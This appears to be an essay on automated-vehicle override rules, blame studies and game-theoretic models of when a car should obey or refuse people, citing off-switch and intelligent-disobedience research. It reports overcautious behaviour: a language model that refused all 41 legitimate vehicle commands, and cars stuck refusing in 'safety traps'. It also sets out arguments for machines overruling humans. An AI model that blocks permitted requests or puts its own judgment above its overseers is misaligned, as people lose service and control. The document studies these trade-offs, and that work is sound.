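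The drafters discussed the subject separately, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists one proposal on the "suppression of controls" and another on the "state of vehicle controls". Older regulations assume that a human driver can always use the brakes, so experts prepared 93 amendments to existing rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs describes a change to a braking regulation that would let manufacturers disable the braking controls while an automated feature is active.

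Disabling the controls makes sense in a robotaxi that still has a steering wheel, since a drunk passenger could otherwise grab it. It is harder to defend in a car with a fallback user, because she would have to ask the system for control before she could correct its mistake. If the software has not detected a fallen tree, it may not treat her request as urgent. A manufacturer that disconnects her brake pedal should at least give her an independent emergency stop.

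According to AUTOCRYPT, the rules also require the system to verify that a fallback user is ready to drive before it transfers control, and to seek a mitigated risk condition if she doesn't respond. One criterion is whether she has looked at "the driving task relevant area". A guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides this area into the windscreen, three mirrors, two side windows and the instrument display. She may need to look at only one of these zones or at several, depending on the feature and the situation.

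A driver who looks at a mirror hasn't necessarily understood what is in it. The introduction to Regulation 171 states that monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly detect whether a driver's mind is elsewhere. That limit matters more as driver assistance systems do more by themselves. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, reports that updated UN rules let such systems start manoeuvres, including overtaking, without explicit confirmation from the driver.

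GlobalAutoRegs summarises another proposal from the same road safety group, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Under this proposal, the vehicle would continuously display the information a user needs to take over, for instance through ambient lighting or a change of colour on the dashboard. A driver who can see at a glance who is in control is less likely to brake and wrongly expect the car to steer.

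Sometimes the system should give up control when it meets someone it can't understand. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, acceptable responses to a police officer's instructions include transferring control to the fallback user and switching the system off so that a person can comply. Both depend on the system first recognising that an officer is giving an instruction, which the robotaxis in Austin apparently failed to do.

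In May 2026, the UN working group listed deactivation among the provisions that need amendment or improvement, along with transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. These transitions matter because a driver who takes the wheel might get full manual control, or a car that no longer steers but still keeps its distance from the traffic ahead.

### When the rules take effect

The new rules consist of two instruments. One is a global technical regulation, number 26 in the UN series according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is for countries including the United States, China and Canada, but doesn't bind their manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and must notify the UN forum in writing if it concludes that it can't.

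UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but it isn't law yet, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. If adopted, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have rejected it or given notice that they will not yet apply it.

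Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 handles handover by assigning responsibility. It calls a fallback user the "user-in-charge" and a takeover request a "transition demand". The demand must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, but the Act does not set a number of seconds. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally during that time, and must cope safely if the user never responds. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

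While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity generally ends when she takes control or when the transition period runs out. Immunity protects a person who was legitimately looking away, but it also gives her a reason not to intervene when she sees the car making a mistake, because intervening makes her the driver in a situation the system created. Courts should consider this when they judge an intervention made in the first few seconds.

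### Should the driver always win?

The argument from responsibility is persuasive for driver assistance. If the law holds a person responsible for every movement of the car, the car should do what she tells it. The argument is weaker at Level 3, where she isn't responsible during part of the trip.

Sensor failure is a better reason to let a Level 3 driver override the car. A driver could have stopped the Cruise car after its software misjudged where the pedestrian was. A car detects imminent collisions least reliably when its sensors are faulty, so its software should stop suppressing the driver's input once it detects a sensor fault. Drivers whose car has resisted them once may also lose trust in it and switch off systems that would have protected them later.

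Cars already act against a driver's apparent wishes in emergencies. Automatic emergency braking slows a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has done too little. Cicchino (2017), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that American cars with this system and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. The system usually makes up for inaction, so it rarely has to resist the driver. The UN regulation for cars also lets manufacturers give drivers a way to cancel the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor.

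That exception is dangerous if the driver has confused the pedals. UN Regulation 175, which took effect in 2025, covers systems that respond to this mistake. If a driver stamps on the accelerator of a stationary car with an obstacle just ahead, the car limits the acceleration. A driver parked in front of a shop window has hardly any good reason to accelerate hard, so the system is unlikely to block a sensible instruction. But on a motorway, the same pedal movement could be an attempt to get out of a lorry's way.

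A driver who is asleep or ill may give no instruction, so the car needs to respond differently. UN Regulation 171 requires driver-assistance systems to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both. If she ignores the warnings and does not use the controls, the system must stop the car. Another UN rule covers the risk mitigation function, which can steer the car to a stop once it has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive.

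An unconscious driver may still be pressing the accelerator, so if any pressure on it cancelled an automatic stop, the system would fail in some of the cases where it is most needed. Designers can require the same evidence they use for an override, such as a grip on the wheel together with eyes on the road. They should keep cancelling easy for a driver who shows those signs, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous and a healthy driver may have missed the alarm over the sound of the radio.

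Drivers who intend harm are rarer and harder to stop. In December 2016, a man drove a stolen lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin. German media reported that investigators believed the lorry's automatic braking had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres, which probably saved lives. The system only had to detect that the lorry was hitting things, not recognise an attack. An override rule that applies only while the car is driving itself would be much less effective, because an attacker can switch the automation off beforehand.

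### Whom people blame

People's judgements after a crash may influence which of these designs manufacturers choose. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested those judgements with short stories about cars that had two drivers. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver watched and could override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine.

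Each participant read two stories. In the "bad intervention" story, the primary driver correctly kept the car on course, but the secondary driver steered it into another lane and killed a pedestrian. In the "missed intervention" story, the primary driver kept going towards a pedestrian, the secondary driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they found no significant difference between them.

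The first study had 786 participants in the United States, recruited online. These are its average ratings for the cars that a human and a machine shared:

| Who drove, and who could override | Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drove, machine could override | Bad intervention by the machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drove, human could override | Bad intervention by the human | 87 | 16 |
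| Human drove, machine could override | Both made a mistake | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drove, human could override | Both made a mistake | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less, whichever role it had. The presence of a human seems to have lowered the machine's blame, since in cars with two machine drivers, each machine received a blame score of about 68 for the same mistake.

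The second study, with 779 participants, compared cars that had both a human and a machine driver with cars that had only one driver. Participants gave a fully autonomous car 76 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian. They gave the machine 60 points when it drove with a human watching, and 49 when it watched a human drive. They also gave 33 points to the person in the fully autonomous car, who had no part in the driving.

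Awad and colleagues tested whether people excused machines because they thought them less competent, and found they did not. The pattern disappeared in their third study, of 973 people, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Blame was fairly low for everyone in those cases, perhaps because participants disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

The researchers conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human also made a mistake, and that central safety regulation may be needed to correct this. They point to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which the press spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. A later verdict only partly supports their conclusion. In August 2025, a Florida jury ruled on a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver had been reaching for his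 phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and a third to Tesla, but ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

### What blame implies for the last word

The ratings suggest that a company has more to fear from a wrong override than from a missed one. Take a car that a human drives and a machine can override, and let p be the probability that the human is about to kill somebody. Suppose that an override saves that person if the human is wrong, but kills somebody if she is right. A company that wanted only to minimise blame would program the machine to override when

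p × 53 > (1 − p) × 84

which means when p is above about 0.61. To minimise deaths, the machine should override whenever p is above 0.5. In 100 cases with p at 0.55, the company's rule would lead to 55 deaths and the better rule to 45. Blame ratings don't convert neatly into damages or lost sales, so the exact gap means little, but its direction helps explain why a manufacturer might choose not to use the suppression that Regulation 157 permits.

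The experiments' bad-intervention story differs somewhat from that suppression because the machine steers into a pedestrian, whereas a car that blocks a driver's swerve stays in its lane. People might judge blocking the swerve more leniently, or they might be angrier because the driver had tried to prevent the crash and the car had stopped her. A new experiment could test this by adding a driver who turns the wheel in time and a machine that cancels the turn.

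The results also suggest that giving the human the final say does not fully settle who is responsible. When the machine drove and the human failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine, although the machine had made the first mistake. A manufacturer could therefore gain from keeping a human override that people can rarely use in time. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. The British immunity applies that principle to criminal law, though it can't stop the public from blaming the user.

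Regulators could counter the incentive by testing both kinds of mistake. An examiner would steer a test car towards a dummy motorcyclist to see whether the car resists, then steer round a real obstacle hidden from its sensors to see whether it yields. Cars on the road should record every driver input they suppress, along with what their sensors detected at the time. Without that record, a driver would have little chance of proving that the car had resisted her.

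## When is a vehicle that can refuse instructions safer than one that always obeys?

A vehicle that can refuse instructions is safer than one that always obeys if it prevents more harm by refusing bad instructions than it causes by refusing good ones. Any such vehicle will sometimes refuse a good instruction, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of refusal happens and how much harm it prevents or causes. For example, a car that blocks its driver's swerve may save a motorcyclist, or it may hit a ladder that its sensors missed.

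### The obedience threshold

Let p be the probability that an instruction is right, meaning that obeying it would turn out better than refusing. Let A be the harm of obeying a wrong instruction and B the harm of refusing a right one. Obeying then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and refusing has an expected harm of p × B. Obeying is better when

p > A / (A + B)

The test for a possible impostor directing traffic was a special case of this rule. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

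The instruction itself is evidence, because people are more likely to give an instruction when they have a reason. Suppose p is 0.2 before anyone speaks, and that people give this instruction 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Once somebody has given it, p becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If a passenger asks the car to stop in a quiet street, a needless stop might have a harm of 1 and ignoring a real emergency a harm of 5. The car should then stop if the probability that the passenger is right is above 1/6, or 0.17. If the passenger orders the car to drive on with a person close ahead, wrongly obeying might have a harm of 50 and wrongly refusing a harm of 5, which raises the threshold to 0.91. If the passenger's probability of being right is between 0.17 and 0.91 in both cases, the car should obey the request to stop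 but refuse the order to drive on.

With these figures, the car should have stopped even without a request, since 0.2 is already above the threshold of 0.17. On an ordinary trip, the starting probability would be lower. If it is 0.05, a request raises it to 0.32, so the car should stop only if asked.

Frequent misuse makes a request to stop weaker evidence that there is a good reason to stop. If passengers also ask in half the cases where there is no good reason, a request raises the probability of a good reason only from 0.05 to 0.09, and the car should ignore it. The car should start ignoring requests when passengers ask in about 24 per cent of such cases. People who press the button for fun therefore make it less useful to someone who is ill.

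The passenger's word would be enough to justify driving on only if people gave that order wrongly no more than about 2 per cent of the time. A second opinion helps more. If a remote employee is as reliable as the passenger and judges independently, their agreement raises p from 0.2 to 0.95, above the threshold of 0.91. But if hitting the person counts as 500 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 0.99 and their agreement is not enough. Much of the dispute over such orders is therefore about how bad a mistake would be, which better evidence about the passenger can't settle.

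### Why an uncertain machine should defer

A vehicle can also propose an action and let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine has reason to do this. The robot in the paper is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

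Suppose a robotaxi has found a way through some roadworks. Driving through is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and staying put is worth 0. Driving through without asking is therefore worth −5 on average. If the car first asks a person who always judges correctly, she allows the manoeuvre when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −20, so asking is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = +5 on average.

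Asking is best because the human's answer carries information that the car lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The advantage disappears if the human's choice is unrelated to what is good for her, because it then carries no more useful information than a lightning strike that switches the robot off.

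Now suppose the person errs at a rate e, whether the manoeuvre is good or bad. Asking is worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.5 × e × 20 = 5 − 15e

This reaches zero at e = 1/3. If she is wrong more often than that, the car does better to stay put without asking.

Whether the car should ask also depends on how confident it is. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 90 per cent, acting without asking is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11e, so asking is better only if she errs less than 18 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

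*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain machine, by contrast, would defer so often that it would be of little use. Waymo's cars behaved similarly in the San Francisco blackout, when they waited for confirmation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' mathematics depends on the convenient assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That seems reasonable for an engineer supervising a robot in a laboratory, but a driver who wakes up in a car travelling at 130 km/h may make her worst decision when the stakes are highest.

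### When inferring preferences beats obeying orders

A machine can try to work out what the person would want instead of asking. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses orders to infer the person's preferences. In the paper's model, each action has features, which for a car might be speed and smoothness. The person gives each feature a weight, and the robot can see the features but not the weights. She usually orders the action that suits her best, but sometimes makes mistakes. The inferring robot estimates the weights from her orders so far, then takes the action that scores highest under those estimates.

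A passenger who has chosen gentle driving on forty trips might select the sporty setting by accident. A car that always obeys would accelerate hard, whereas one that infers what the passenger wants might keep driving gently.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model and ideally infers a person's preferences from her orders, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if she ever makes mistakes. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. A person who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are less reliable evidence.

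These results can reverse when the robot's model of what the person wants is wrong. When Milli and colleagues removed features that mattered to the person from the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot obeyed more than it would have with a correct model, but it still outperformed the one that always obeyed.

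Suppose a car's model assumes that passengers care only about reducing travel time and energy use. A woman with a broken rib asks for a route that takes longer and uses more energy but avoids a cobbled street. No weighting of time and energy can make her route the best one, so the car treats her request as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect this fault. One version of their robot would be expected to follow nearly any person's first order, because some set of preferences can almost always explain a single order. If the robot would reject many first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. In a simulation, they had a robot obey ten orders while checking whether it would have rejected each one had it come first. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well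 when none were missing.

A robotaxi company could run the same check on recorded requests before letting its cars refuse any. During a trial period, the cars could safely obey every request about routes, but not orders that could injure somebody.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". They say a car should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. This is good advice when a mistake would harm only the person giving the order. Their model gives the person and the robot the same goal and does not account for a cyclist whom the order would endanger.

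### The guide dog comparison

A guide dog obeys most commands, but refuses to lead its handler into the road when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that artificial assistants need the same ability. She describes a five-step process she developed earlier with Peter Stone. The assistant has a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the handler wants now, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks that plan against the standing goal. If the plan conflicts with the goal, the assistant suggests another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses.

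Mirsky also sorts disobedience by how much autonomy it takes:

| Level | What disobedience involves | One of Mirsky's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing deliberate, though a fault may look like it | A factory robot arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| 1 | Giving help that the user did not accept | A grammar checker corrects an error after the user dismisses the suggestion |
| 2 | Ignoring an instruction | A guide dog refuses to cross the road |
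| 3 | Taking control from the person for a short time | A guide dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle |
| 4 | Breaking a built-in constraint | A car exceeds the speed limit because a passenger is in a medical crisis |
| 5 | Rejecting the mission | A farm management program switches to a crop outside its instructions |

Mirsky based this scale on the levels of driving automation, but the two scales measure different things. For example, a Level 4 robotaxi that refuses to drive at a pedestrian shows only level 2 disobedience.

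Mirsky's speeding car is much harder to defend than her guide dog, because the dog's refusal keeps a person out of danger while the car's speeding puts other people at greater risk. Passengers who are running late could also falsely report chest pain to make the car speed. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. She recommends setting clear limits on when a machine may act by itself and leaving ultimate control with its human designers.

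*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this comparison as a mathematical game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but among those that don't, it can't tell the harmful from the harmless. The follower can, and it scores a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other. Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the goal exists, the best strategies for both players lead to the goal, even though the follower gets no reward for arriving.

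The game can also contain "safety traps", in which no available action reaches the goal. In a trap, the follower can keep blocking harmful proposals and scoring points forever. A robotaxi in a similar situation would stay stopped in the road, correctly rejecting bad suggestions while nobody found a good one. If its designer rewarded it only for avoiding harm, the reward would not reflect that failure.

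The guide dog comparison works because a handler who stays on the kerb is safe. The same is true in the game, where disobeying leaves everything as it was. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change. A car that refuses to move off a railway crossing is in more danger the longer it stays there.

### Refusals in driving experiments

*Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) tested how 24 people in a driving simulator reacted when the car overruled them. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and the participant's car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the researchers distracted participants with a phone task so that they would miss a turn, and the car braked hard and made the turn for them.

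Afterwards, 23 of the 24 participants wanted the safety function in their own car. Opinions on the forced turn were mixed, and many participants steered or used the pedals against it. Most also kept pressing the accelerator during the emergency manoeuvre, so a car that treated pedal pressure as a deliberate override would have cancelled the manoeuvre.

Their support was fragile. When asked about the idea in general terms, only eight were willing to give the car control in critical situations. Fourteen said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically and lost their trust. Other drivers may be less accepting, because all the participants came from Bosch, which makes car components, or a nearby university, and nearly all described themselves as keen on technology. A later dissertation from the same project, *Guardian angel* (2022), again found high acceptance in dangerous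 situations, but in harmless ones acceptance depended on how aggressively people drove.

Other researchers have tested whether software refuses the right instructions. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving system that was given 138 requests and blocked all 23 unsafe ones, such as running a red light, and none of the safe ones. Most of these requests were easy to classify from their wording, but predicting danger from the traffic was harder. In simulation, the system detected 94.6 per cent of dangerous actions and had a false-alarm rate of 2.9 per cent. A simpler method, which assumed that other vehicles would keep their current speed and direction, had a false-alarm rate of 6.1 per cent in simulation but 17 per cent on recorded real traffic.

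These rates give a rough answer to when a car that can refuse is safer. Let w be the share of instructions that are wrong, r the share of wrong instructions the car refuses, and f the share of right ones it refuses. The ability to refuse reduces total harm when

w × r × A > (1 − w) × f × B

With the harms of 50 and 5 from the earlier order to drive on, and a car that judges instructions as well as the system judged simulated actions, refusing is worthwhile if more than about 0.3 per cent of such orders are wrong. With the simpler method's rates on real traffic, the threshold is about 2 per cent. For the stop request, with harms of 1 and 5, the two thresholds are about 13 and 48 per cent. A mediocre detector is therefore good enough to justify refusing dangerous orders to proceed, but even a good one may do more harm than good if it can veto requests to stop.

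A refusal also has to be a response to the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models twice in the same scene with opposite instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight on. In 93.2 per cent of the successful runs in its main simulator, the model failed when given the opposite instruction. A car that always turns left will appear to obey a passenger who asks it to turn left and refuse one who asks it to go straight on, even though neither instruction has any effect. Developers should therefore test refusals in pairs too, giving the same instruction when it is unsafe and when it is safe. In *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), a simulated car told to turn left at 8 metres per second without stopping went straight on when that speed would have caused a collision. The same car should make the turn when the road is clear, and *SafeDriveVLA* shows it following other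 turn and lane-change instructions in safe conditions.

A car that refuses every command will also never carry out an unsafe one. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, gave language models 202 voice commands, such as unlocking the doors, along with the speaker's role and the state of the vehicle. The models could carry out the command, refuse it, ask for confirmation or choose one of four other responses. With only general safety guidance, a small model carried out none of the 161 commands that called for another response, but it also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. With detailed rules, the same model refused only 17 of those 41 but wrongly carried out six other commands. The three strongest models each wrongly carried out two or three. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer of software should check permissions and the vehicle's state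 before any command takes effect.

### Where roads differ from the models

In the off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to benefit the person who can switch it off, but on the road, other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a passenger orders the car through a closed construction zone. For her, the harm is 2 if the car wrongly obeys and 5 if it wrongly refuses, so the threshold for obeying is 0.29. If wrongly obeying would also cause the road crew a harm of 30, the threshold rises to 0.86. A car that counted only its passenger's interests would obey far too often.

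Different interests also give people a reason to lie. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the human has no incentive to send the robot a false message, which makes sense when the robot serves only her. But a passenger late for a flight can gain by falsely telling the car that someone is chasing her, while a cyclist bears the risk.

The vehicle also has little time to wait for an answer, and the basic game leaves out the effect of delay. If the delay in the roadworks example reduces the score by 2 points, asking is worth 3 − 15e, so it helps only if the person is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time, rather than 33. If the delay reduces the score by 5 points, asking gains nothing even if the person is never wrong.

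The vehicle's confidence is least reliable when it disagrees with a person. Suppose a car and its driver, who can also see the road, each misjudge whether the path is clear 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, so the car is right in only half the cases where it would have to overrule her. If the driver is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the car's error rate stays the same, the car is right in about 92 per cent of disagreements.

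Some systems, such as *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), choose between the human's plan and the vehicle's by comparing uncertainty and confidence. In the Cruise crash, the software misjudged the location of the woman under the car, and comparing confidence would not have helped if the software's confidence was high. Developers should measure how often the vehicle is right in recorded disagreements with the human, because its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in those cases.

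People also adapt to a rule once they know it, as the attackers who trap robotaxis have done. If companies let passengers release the car by reporting an attack, some would make false reports to get through crowds. The rate of wrong instructions in the first example might then rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, and p would fall from 0.69 to 0.31. A threshold based on last year's behaviour can therefore be wrong soon after the company announces it.

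### Fixed rules and case-by-case estimates

A company could have the car estimate p, A and B for every instruction, or it could work out the answers in advance and write them as rules. A court can tell from a single recording whether the car followed a rule such as "never move towards a person less than two metres away". But if the car calculated a 93 per cent chance that an order was right and somebody was hurt, the injury wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong. The court would need many similar cases to find out whether such orders are right 93 per cent of the time.

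Estimates are also easier to change quietly than rules. An engineer who wants fewer blocked streets can reduce the harm assigned to a mistake from 50 to 20, which lowers the threshold for driving on from 0.91 to 0.80. Nobody outside the company would notice, whereas a change to the two-metre rule would be visible in the car's behaviour.

A fixed rule applies even when it produces a bad result. For example, Doug Fulop stayed trapped because Waymo refused to direct a car away from someone nearby. A narrower rule, such as one that forbids only movement towards people, can often avoid this.

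Autonomous vehicles should probably follow fixed rules where a mistake could kill someone outside the vehicle, and use estimates for other decisions. The rules should sit in separate software, as Afroze and colleagues propose, so that a persuasive passenger or a faulty estimate can't change them. The check on remote advice in German law already works somewhat like this. Estimates are better suited to choosing where to stop or whether to ask a passenger to confirm a new destination, because a wrong answer there usually does little harm and is easy to correct.

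### Requests to stop and requests to proceed

The table applies the threshold to the main kinds of instruction, again with invented harms.

| Instruction | A: harm of wrongly obeying | B: harm of wrongly refusing | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer signals the car to stop | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| A passenger changes the destination | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| A passenger asks to stop in a quiet street | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
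| An officer waves the car through a red light, and the junction is visibly clear | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| A driver steers towards a motorcyclist the car has detected | 50 | 20 | 0.71 |
| A passenger orders the car to drive on with a person close ahead | 50 | 5 | 0.91 |
| A remote assistant says a school bus has no active signals | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The car should obey most requests to stop without asking for a reason, because a needless stop usually causes only a short delay, whereas a collision cannot be undone. If the car doubts the request, it should use those doubts to choose where to stop. It should obey a request to proceed only if its own sensors or a second person support the request, or if the way is visibly clear.

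The difference depends on where the car is, however. If a passenger asks to stop while the car is on a railway crossing, obeying at once could cause a harm of 50 and waiting a harm of 5, which gives a threshold of 0.91. The car should clear the crossing first, which takes less than three seconds if it has 15 metres to cover at 20 km/h.

A car already standing on the crossing should have a very low threshold for obeying an order to drive on. If moving off needlessly has a harm of 5 and staying in front of a train has a harm of 100, the car should obey when p is above 0.05, provided nobody is in its path. The same reasoning applies in a smoke-filled tunnel or in front of an ambulance, where staying put may also do irreversible harm.

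A rule that always favours stopping would fail in places such as railway crossings, tunnels and fire station exits. Designers can mark many of these places on the map in advance and give the car a fixed rule to leave them before it stops. A court could check that rule as easily as the two-metre rule. An ambulance can come up behind the car anywhere, so in that case the car has to rely on its sensors and on people outside telling it to move.
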